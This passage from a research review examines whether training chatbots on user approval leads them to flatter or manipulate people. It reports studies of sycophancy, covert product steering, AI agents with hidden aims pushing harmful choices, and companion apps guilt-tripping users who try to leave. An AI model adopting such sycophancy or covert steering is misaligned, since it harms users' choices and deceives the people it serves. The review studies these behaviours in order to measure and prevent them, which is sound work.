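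The evidence comes from a single training run, and training a model on invented documents could change it in ways the researchers did not intend. They also had to adjust the method a good deal before it gave reliable results. More importantly for manipulation, an automatic grader has no feelings to flatter and no beliefs to change. The researchers suggest that a chatbot trained on people's ratings may be most sensitive to what earns approval in conversation, but most of their tests were short programming tasks, and none used a human grader. Their results show that training can make a model follow its grader against its developer's wishes, but it is not yet known whether a model would learn to manipulate a human grader in the same way.

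### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case in which approval training may have gone wrong in a product. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Three days later, OpenAI published a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Together, they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. So adding the thumbs-up ratings may have mattered partly because it diluted that signal. A developer who tested each change only on its own could miss this kind of interaction.

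OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The expert testers who felt uneasy therefore had only their impressions to set against the favourable A/B test. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and be willing to block a release over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

The episode is weak evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the ratings.

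### Training on live reactions

An experiment at Meta comes much closer to isolating the effect of user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a heart from users, then used its predictions as part of the training signal for a chatbot. They trained three versions with the same helpfulness and safety training, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted hearts. They then randomly assigned real users to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

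| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | About 100 | About 110 | About 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in the last column amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, because people rarely leave one. It is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because Han and colleagues assigned users to versions at random but analysed every prompt as if it came from a different person. A few enthusiastic users could therefore make the result look more certain than it is.

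In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, probably because people leave hearts at the end of pleasant conversations. The model learned to end conversations. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in one example it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This doesn't look much like manipulation, because the model was producing more of something that tended to accompany approval, whether or not it pleased anyone.

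Other changes are more relevant to steering. The chatbot became more cheerful and effusive, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted hearts also tended to score justified refusals low, since people seldom reward a chatbot for saying no. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to offset this, but safety still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

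Meta chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. That is a reasonable commercial reason, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was good for those people, since people also return to things that are bad for them.

Han and colleagues varied only the weight on hearts, so their experiment is good evidence that training on live reactions changes a chatbot's manner and gets more approval from real users. The live test did not measure what those users later believed, bought or did, but a dark pattern experiment on the same three groups could have.

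### Do people reward the replies that change them?

Approval training can teach steering only if people give better ratings to replies that influence them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided with either them or the forum. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

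In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point lower. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own conflicts.

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, were more willing to use it again and thought its answers were better. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that its quality ratings were about 9% higher, both in an imagined dispute and in the live conversations. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, even an advantage of that size could change a model a great deal over many rounds of training if these ratings were the only signal.

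The experiments recorded what people said they intended to do straight after the conversation, but didn't check whether they later apologised. The comparison chatbot was more likely to tell people they were wrong, so it was not a neutral baseline. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing.

Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. This shows that sycophancy was common in commercial chatbots, but not that approval training caused it, because the researchers didn't compare the models with versions that hadn't had such training.

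### What users reward outside experiments

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in real users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. An automated system read more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It flagged those with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Examples include a chatbot confirming that someone is the victim of a conspiracy, or writing every message that a user sends to a romantic partner.

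Severe cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. The most common severe type, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general.

The ratings were also higher than usual when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. They were much lower when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it. Some of these users said things like "it wasn't me". People can give a bad rating to influence they recognise and regret, but ratings are least useful when the influence has worked best, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to mark the chatbot down for agreeing.

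Nobody assigned these users to different replies, so we don't know how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. People who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may also rate replies more generously than other users do. Flagged conversations became more common over the year, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a change in the models, in the users, or only in which users left ratings.

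The researchers also tested whether a preference model, the separate model that scores replies during training, would make the problem worse. They had a Claude model draft 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies from a chatbot. They generated 32 replies to each conversation, then picked the one a standard preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of those replies. If the preference model gave higher scores to disempowering replies, more of the picked replies should have been disempowering as the sets grew.

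Disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common. The system that classified the replies was unreliable, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any training on human preferences pushes models towards harmful influence. The preference model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset some of what users reward when they press thumbs-up. But the preference model did not discourage disempowering replies either, so training with it would have done little to reduce them in a model that already gave them.

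## What have experiments with conversational agents found?

Several teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots and recorded what they then believed, chose or did. The effects vary widely. In one experiment, a chatbot that promoted certain books nearly tripled the share of people who picked them. In another, a chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against people's views on an economic policy and moved opinion by about one percentage point. In both cases, the researchers had told the chatbot which direction to steer people.

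### Steering a purchase

Shopping experiments resemble the dark pattern studies most closely, and they are already commercially relevant. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of whether language models follow instructions to favour sponsored products, reports that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. They asked 528 people in the UK to chat for ten minutes with a shopping assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami, then say which one they would buy. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, had hidden instructions to favour *Norwegian Wood* with some people and *Kafka on the Shore* with others, and not to lie to either group.

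One participant liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant acknowledged that *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish fall from the sky, might suit this taste better than *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic story about love and loss. It still recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a chance to try something new.

Werner and colleagues estimate that reversing the direction of the steering would have changed about 36% of choices. The experiment had no neutral assistant, so this figure combines the effects of steering people towards a book and steering them away from it. If choices with a neutral assistant would have fallen midway between those of the two groups, steering in each direction shifted choices by about 18 percentage points. The purchase was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by going along with the assistant.

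Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report a larger and more realistic test in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 and told them they would receive it. Software picked a fifth of the books on display at random and treated them as sponsored, so about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book if promotion had no effect.

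| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels and with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

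Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Talking to a chatbot instead of using a search engine made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the rate by 34 points compared with the neutral chatbot. The results were similar for all five models tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

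Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels offer little protection, but the labels may have helped more than this suggests. The 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a true drop of about 12 points. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to see labels or not. They tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new recruits. Still, more than half of the people who saw the labels chose a sponsored book, far above 20%.

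### Steering people towards worse options

Software had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether a chatbot could lead people to choose something bad for them. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imaginary situations involving either money or emotional difficulties.

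Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options were products that did not exist, went beyond what the person needed, or would make the person dependent on them. The harmful emotional options were withdrawing from the problem, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent.

The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option. A third agent had a similar aim and a set of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

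| | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option, money | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option, emotions | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the agent helpful, money | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
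| Found the agent helpful, emotions | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for the money scenarios, 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one. The table uses the figures in the results section because they match the effect size Sabour and colleagues report (Cohen's h of 0.68), while the abstract's figures would give 0.54.

On either set of figures, the manipulative agents had a large effect. If the groups were about equal, each had fewer than 40 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. More than a quarter of financial decisions also moved to a harmful option after a conversation with the neutral agent. Some people may have found the scenarios confusing or taken little care over choices that did not affect them.

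The neutral agent also led many people to the best option. The gap between the groups therefore includes both the effect of the manipulative agent's bad advice and the effect of missing the neutral agent's good advice.

### Did people notice, and did they mind?

In Werner and colleagues' experiment, 61% of people noticed that the assistant was steering them. This was easier to notice than usual, because the researchers had told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. But even people who correctly identified the favoured book were more likely to choose it.

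Salvi and colleagues gave no such hint to people who talked to the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, and only 22.3% of those people reported any bias. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its persuasion, 14.6% did. The detection score for the labelled version, only 35.1% although the labels were on the screen, is harder to interpret. Some people probably saw the labels but did not think of a labelled promotion as bias, in which case the score understates how many people noticed the promotion.

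In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, people were about as likely to call the manipulative agent helpful as the neutral one, so training on their ratings would barely favour the neutral agent. In the money scenarios, the neutral agent led by more than 10 points, but the groups were small enough that the gap could be due to chance.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared chatbots with no advertisements, labelled advertisements and unlabelled advertisements in a study of 179 people. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and gave higher ratings to replies that contained unlabelled ones. Once they learned about the advertisements, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

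Salvi and colleagues also tested how much people valued the book they had chosen by offering them a dollar to give it up. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot. It fell by 1.2 points in the search engine group, which could be due to chance.

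The researchers argue that the chatbots produced genuine conviction, since most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning the truth. But the share who kept it fell by 5 percentage points from about 35%, so roughly one in seven changed their minds. Most people had also preferred a dollar to a book that cost over $7 on average, so they can't have been very attached to their choice. The test shows that people did not feel badly cheated over a novel, but it is weak evidence about how they would feel after buying an expensive insurance policy.

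### Do manipulative tactics make a chatbot more effective?

In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the agent given a set of psychological tactics changed no more decisions than the agent given only a hidden aim. But in the money scenarios, 28.9% of the people who talked to it mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the simpler agent.

The largest experiment of this kind supports the same conclusion. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much it changed people's beliefs and actions (efficacy).

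Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third of them then talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. The rest had no conversation and instead read information cards that favoured one side.

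The researchers recorded whether people strengthened their original view or switched sides. A view counted as strengthened only if it moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale. In the policy experiment, participants could also sign a petition and donate part of a bonus worth about $3 to a campaign group. In the other experiments, they could ask to speak to an adviser, and either invest a small bonus or give some of it up for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants did not know this when they decided.

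The policy experiment provides the clearest comparison and is the only one in which Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics. An automated judge checked each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and blaming or disparaging outsiders.

| Public policy | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
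| Replies containing a manipulative tactic | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. The experiment can't rule out a modest increase in influence from the tactics, since the true difference in switching sides could be as large as 10 points. Even so, the rate of manipulative replies was a poor predictor of how many people each model influenced.

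The table below shows the results for all three subjects as odds ratios relative to the information cards. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with the model. The first number in each cell is for the model with only a hidden goal, and the second is for the model that was also told to manipulate.

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | 1.39 / 1.46 | 3.53 / 4.76 | 0.73 / 1.04 |
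| Switched sides | 1.83 / 2.10 | 3.05 / 3.44 | 0.79 / 1.42 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.25 / 1.34 | 1.16 / 1.20 | 1.05 / 1.07 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.38 / 1.52 | 1.02 / 1.16 |

The two models differed significantly in only three of these twelve comparisons: strengthened views in finance, and both measures of belief in health. The model instructed to manipulate was more effective in all three. Nobody counted tactics in those conversations, so it isn't clear whether the tactics caused the differences.

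Actions changed much less than opinions. In the policy experiment, the model with instructions to manipulate raised the share of people who switched sides by about 18 percentage points, but it raised the share who donated by less than 3 points, an increase that could be due to chance. In the finance experiment, it raised the share who invested their bonus from 52% to 62%. Measuring only opinions would have suggested a much larger effect on behaviour than the researchers found.

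Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual tactics. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it disparaged outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did.

The model chose when to use each tactic and may have used fear or guilt with people who were already resisting, so we can't conclude that frightening people backfires. To measure the effect of fear, researchers would have to randomly assign which conversations include it.

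### Influence without obvious manipulation

If openly manipulative tactics add so little, something else must account for the large effects in these experiments. Salvi and colleagues compared how their persuasive chatbots described sponsored books and other books. The chatbots almost always praised sponsored books in glowing terms. They rarely made up claims, and did so only 3 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others.

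The habits most closely associated with successful steering were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them so briefly that they sounded dull. These are only associations, but they suggest that a test for false statements would miss much of the steering, because a comparison can be unfair even when every sentence about a rival book is true.

Some effective influence may not be manipulative. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters, even when the debaters chose their subjects, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

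The AI system's advantage seems to have come mainly from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system that was limited to human speed and length in its replies. Supplying relevant facts is rational persuasion if the facts are accurate and fairly selected. High efficacy is therefore a poor sign of frequent manipulative tactics, and vice versa.

### Why a chatbot did worse than a set of cards

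In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiment, the model with only a hidden goal was less effective than the cards. Among people who had no preference or already leaned towards the supplement it promoted, 50% strengthened their view, compared with 58% for the cards.

The health cards may have been unusually convincing. They looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, with lines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!" The finance cards gave analysts' views, and only 17% of people strengthened their view after reading them. This difference helps explain why the same model looked powerful in finance and weak in health.

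The model also seems to have performed badly on health. People rated its helpfulness there at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in public policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suggest that its built-in safeguards on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Whatever the cause, the model was less persuasive than a good set of reviews. The result doesn't show that talking to the model weakened people's views, because every group received slanted information.

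Akbulut and colleagues also found differences between countries. In public policy and health, Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to commit money or take other action, although fewer of them strengthened their views. But this comparison combined people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so the differences may reflect how people in each country generally respond to surveys and offers, rather than how easily an AI system can influence them.

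### Companion apps that discourage people from leaving

In the experiments so far, the researchers supplied the agents' motive for steering users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first examined unmodified versions of six popular apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye.

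Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for attempts to keep the user talking. They found them in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They asked 1,161 people to talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six scripted lines, and people could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

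| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye and good wishes | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm in a role-play and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving without giving an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
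| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. This figure makes the effect seem larger than it is, because people sent almost no messages after the plain goodbye. The largest increase in time spent was about sixfold, or 82 seconds.

Unlike the other replies, the plain goodbye also gave people nothing to answer, so a harmless question might have kept some of them talking too. Many stayed only to be polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. The app would still count those messages as engagement.

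People's answers afterwards suggest that they stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a separate experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to call the app manipulative and to say they would stop using it. A company that judges its chatbot by conversation length could therefore adopt a tactic that eventually drives customers away.

The audit measured how often the apps used these tactics, and the experiment measured how well the tactics worked, but neither shows where the behaviour came from. A developer could have asked for it in the chatbot's instructions, or rewarded long conversations during training. Some apps let users create the characters, so a chatbot may act possessive because a user wrote its character that way. Romantic fiction in the models' training data is another possible source.

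### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments consisted of a single session, usually about a subject the researchers had chosen, whereas people use chatbots for months and mostly talk about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence under these everyday conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

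| | Shift in attitude | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a political argument. Their work is good evidence against the idea that a few slanted remarks in everyday conversations will transform people's opinions. It also shows how much an experiment can inflate an effect by making everyone discuss the same subject.

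The result is less reassuring about shopping or personal advice. Someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy already wants a recommendation, so the chatbot has an immediate opportunity to influence the choice.

The chatbot also quietly argued against what people already believed. A model that learned to please its users would be more likely to agree with them, like the sycophantic chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so its effect over eight weeks could be very different.

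### Most of these models were told to steer

The experiments differ in what they measured, but the steering nearly always came from the researchers.

| Experiment | Source of the steering | Comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | Instructions to favour one novel | Instructions to favour the other | 36 points in choices |
| Salvi and colleagues | Instructions to promote sponsored books | Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 34 points in choices |
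| Sabour and colleagues | Hidden aim of promoting a harmful option | Neutral agent | 29 to 33 points in harmful switches |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Hidden goal, with or without instructions to manipulate | Slanted information cards | Up to 32 points in beliefs and 10 in spending |
| De Freitas and colleagues, experiment | Scripted replies | Plain goodbye | 26 to 82 seconds |
| Velez and colleagues | Covert arguments against the user's view | Ordinary chatbot | 1 point in opinions |

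These studies mainly measure capability. They are strong evidence that current models can change people's choices when instructed to, often without people noticing. This matters in itself, because a company can instruct its chatbot to sell something. The studies are much weaker evidence about what a model does when nobody has given it a goal.

Even in Akbulut and colleagues' gentler condition, the model had a hidden goal, so the 8.8% rate of manipulative replies is not its natural rate. They came closer to measuring the natural rate in policy conversations with simulated users, where manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal, and 1.9% in a control condition. The first two rates were more than twice as high as in conversations with real people, so the 1.9% may also be too high.

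In these experiments, only the companion apps steered people without a researcher instructing them to, and De Freitas and colleagues had no earlier versions of the apps to test. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to models that differed only in their amount of approval training.

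## What should the model be compared with?

The measured effect of a chatbot can almost triple depending on what researchers compare it with. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, told chatbots to argue for a political position with British adults, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Talking to GPT-4.5 raised agreement by about 10.5 points compared with having no persuasive conversation, but by only 3.6 points compared with reading a 200-word persuasive message that GPT-4.5 had written.

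Both figures are sound, but neither can show what approval training contributed, because nobody in the comparison groups talked to a version of the model without it. To find that out, researchers need a baseline that differs from the tested model in its approval training and in as little else as possible. There are eight main candidates:

| Baseline | Question the comparison answers | What else can cause a difference |
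|---|---|---|
| The person's earlier answer | How much did answers change during the session? | Second thoughts, answering twice, chance |
| No advice | What does talking to the model do, compared with deciding alone? | Any information the model provides |
| Balanced information | What does a conversation add to a fair summary? | The amount of information, and how fair the summary is |
| Slanted information | Does the model persuade better than a one-sided text? | How convincing the text is |
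| A neutral agent | What does a hidden aim or instruction add? | Good advice from the neutral agent |
| A human adviser | What changes if the model replaces a person? | Speed, patience, knowledge, trust in people |
| The same model before approval training | What did this stage of training change? | General gains in ability and fluency |
| The same model trained equally long on another signal | What did rewarding approval change, compared with rewarding something else? | Side effects of the other signal |

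### Comparisons that leave training out

Participants' own earlier answers are the simplest baseline because they require no second group. But people also change their minds because they have had longer to think, and someone whose first answer was unusually high by chance will probably give a lower one next time. Earlier answers are still worth collecting alongside a randomly assigned comparison group, because they make the estimate more precise and can reveal when the model steers different people in opposite directions.

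Comparing people who talk to the model with people who get no advice measures the total effect of talking to it. This suits a regulator who wants to know how much influence a product has. But it counts every useful fact as influence, so even a chatbot that only read out a price list would have an effect.

Researchers can remove some of that effect by giving the comparison group a written summary, but someone has to decide what counts as balanced. Three arguments for and three against would make a plan that is wrong for nearly everyone look better than it is. The amount of information matters too. Across the persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to argue from facts, which is more than most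 leaflets contain. A slanted summary can also be so convincing that it persuades people more than the model does, making the model's measured effect negative. This may have happened with Akbulut and colleagues' health cards.

A neutral agent, like the one in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, is a good baseline for measuring the effect of instructions but a poor one for detecting habits from training. If the neutral and manipulative agents run on the same model, they share any habits it learned in training, so comparing them won't reveal those habits.

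A human adviser is the obvious comparison for a bank that may replace its staff with a chatbot. The result depends heavily on which human the bank chooses, since an independent adviser and a seller on commission would set very different standards. Models also have advantages unrelated to honesty, such as supplying information faster.

### An invented example

Suppose a company sells an extended warranty and randomly assigns its customers to four groups. In this invented example, 12% of customers who get no advice buy the warranty, and 30% of those who read a brochure do. The other two groups talk to a chatbot. In the group that talks to a checkpoint saved before approval training, 34% buy the warranty, compared with 41% in the group that talks to the approval-trained version.

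| Baseline | Purchase rate | Effect of the approval-trained model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 12% | 29 points | About 30 |
| Brochure | 30% | 11 points | About 290 |
| Earlier checkpoint | 34% | 7 points | About 750 |

The earlier checkpoint already raised sales by 22 points over no advice, so only the other 7 of the 29 points measure what changed during approval training. Reporting all 29 as learned manipulation would overstate the effect of the training fourfold.

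The 11-point effect depends on the quality of the brochure. If the company rewrote it and 45% of readers then bought the warranty, the model's effect would become −4 points, even though approval training would still have added 7.

The last column gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect. The comparison that isolates training needs over 20 times as many people as the comparison with no advice. Researchers may therefore be tempted to run a small experiment with a weak baseline, which will probably produce a large and statistically significant effect but reveal little about training.

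### What else improves during approval training

The 7 points are not yet evidence of manipulation. Training on people's ratings can also teach a model to write more clearly and keep to the subject, and more people will accept a good offer when it is explained more clearly.

Wen and colleagues' results show how hard it is to separate these effects. Their model contradicted itself less after approval training, so some of the rise in accepted wrong answers probably came from greater coherence. The evaluators were still misled, but a model could become more coherent without learning anything specific about what fools people.

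Wen and colleagues ruled out one effect of general ability. They looked only at questions that both versions of the model had got wrong and calculated how often people accepted the wrong answers, so a change in accuracy could not affect the result. This is harder to do with sales, where there may be no right answer. Researchers could instead test how well customers understood the warranty. If customers of the approval-trained model bought more and understood the warranty better, better explanations might account for the extra sales. Steering would be a likelier explanation if they bought more but understood it less.

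The "before" version has to be able to hold a conversation, which rules out a raw model that has only learned to continue text. Wen and colleagues first trained their model to imitate answers and programs from existing datasets. Williams and colleagues started from a chatbot that Meta had already tuned, so their comparison shows what further training on simulated users' feedback added. Any steering the model had learned from Meta's tuning would be present both before and after.

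Comparing two public releases of a model is easier but less informative. Hackenburg and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which they believed were the same size and differed only in the later stages of training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. They estimated that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add about 3.2 points. The later stages can therefore have a large effect on persuasiveness, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the versions, or how much of it involved approval. The researchers also told both versions to persuade people, so the result doesn't show how the versions differ when they haven't been told to.

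### Training on another signal

Researchers can remove much of the general improvement from the comparison by training a second model. They would make two copies of the earlier checkpoint, train one on approval, and train the other for just as long on something else, such as accuracy, so that both get the same amount of practice at the task. If the accuracy-trained copy in the warranty example sold to 38% of customers, 4 of the 7 points would have come from training on either signal, and 3 from rewarding approval instead of accuracy.

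Wen and colleagues' accuracy-trained models come close to this design, and they misled people less often than the approval-trained ones. But the researchers tested them on only 160 of the original 250 questions. On the reading task, the accuracy score also depended only on which answer the model chose, so training did nothing to improve its explanations. Evaluators generally found those explanations unconvincing and often marked themselves as unsure. The approval score did reward convincing explanations, so part of the gap between the models may come from training only one of them to explain its answers. A fairer comparison would also reward the accuracy-trained model for its explanations, perhaps as judged by experts with no time limit.

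The comparison signal can also have side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training five models to sound warmer also made them more sycophantic. If researchers used warmth as the comparison signal, the comparison model would learn some of the sycophancy they were trying to detect, and the effect of approval would look smaller than it is. The models' warmth rose most during the first two passes through the training data, so training two models for the same length of time does not guarantee that they change by the same amount.

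The training method also has to be the same for both signals. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making Meta's Llama models more persuasive. Training them to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added a negligible 0.3 points. Generating at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one a separate model predicted would be most persuasive added 2.3 points. The two methods had the same goal but different effects, so a gap between an approval-trained model and an accuracy-trained one could easily come from a difference in method.

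Developers can avoid several of these problems by varying the weight on approval and keeping the rest of the training the same, as Han and colleagues did at Meta. The comparison then shows the effect of giving approval more weight within a particular mix of signals, which helps developers decide how much weight to give it.

### Is any baseline neutral?

Every baseline also influences people. Even the control screen in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments had to put one button first, and a customer who gets no advice still reads somebody's description of the product. A chatbot has to mention one option first and leave some facts out. If no presentation of a choice is neutral, it seems impossible to measure how far a model has pushed people from the choice they would have made without influence.

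Researchers can avoid needing a neutral midpoint by comparing two directions of influence with each other. Werner and colleagues did this with their two novels, and Akbulut and colleagues varied whether the model argued for or against a policy, and for the safe fund or the risky one. The difference between the two directions shows how much people's choices depend on the presentation.

With an approval-trained model, there is no instruction to reverse, because the model pushes people towards whatever they seem to want. But researchers can randomise the information it has about what they want. Suppose the warranty chatbot's instructions include a note that the customer leans towards buying or against it, and a coin toss decides which. These figures are also invented:

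| | Note that the customer leans towards buying | Note that the customer leans against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 36% buy | 32% buy | 4 points |
| Approval-trained model | 52% buy | 30% buy | 22 points |

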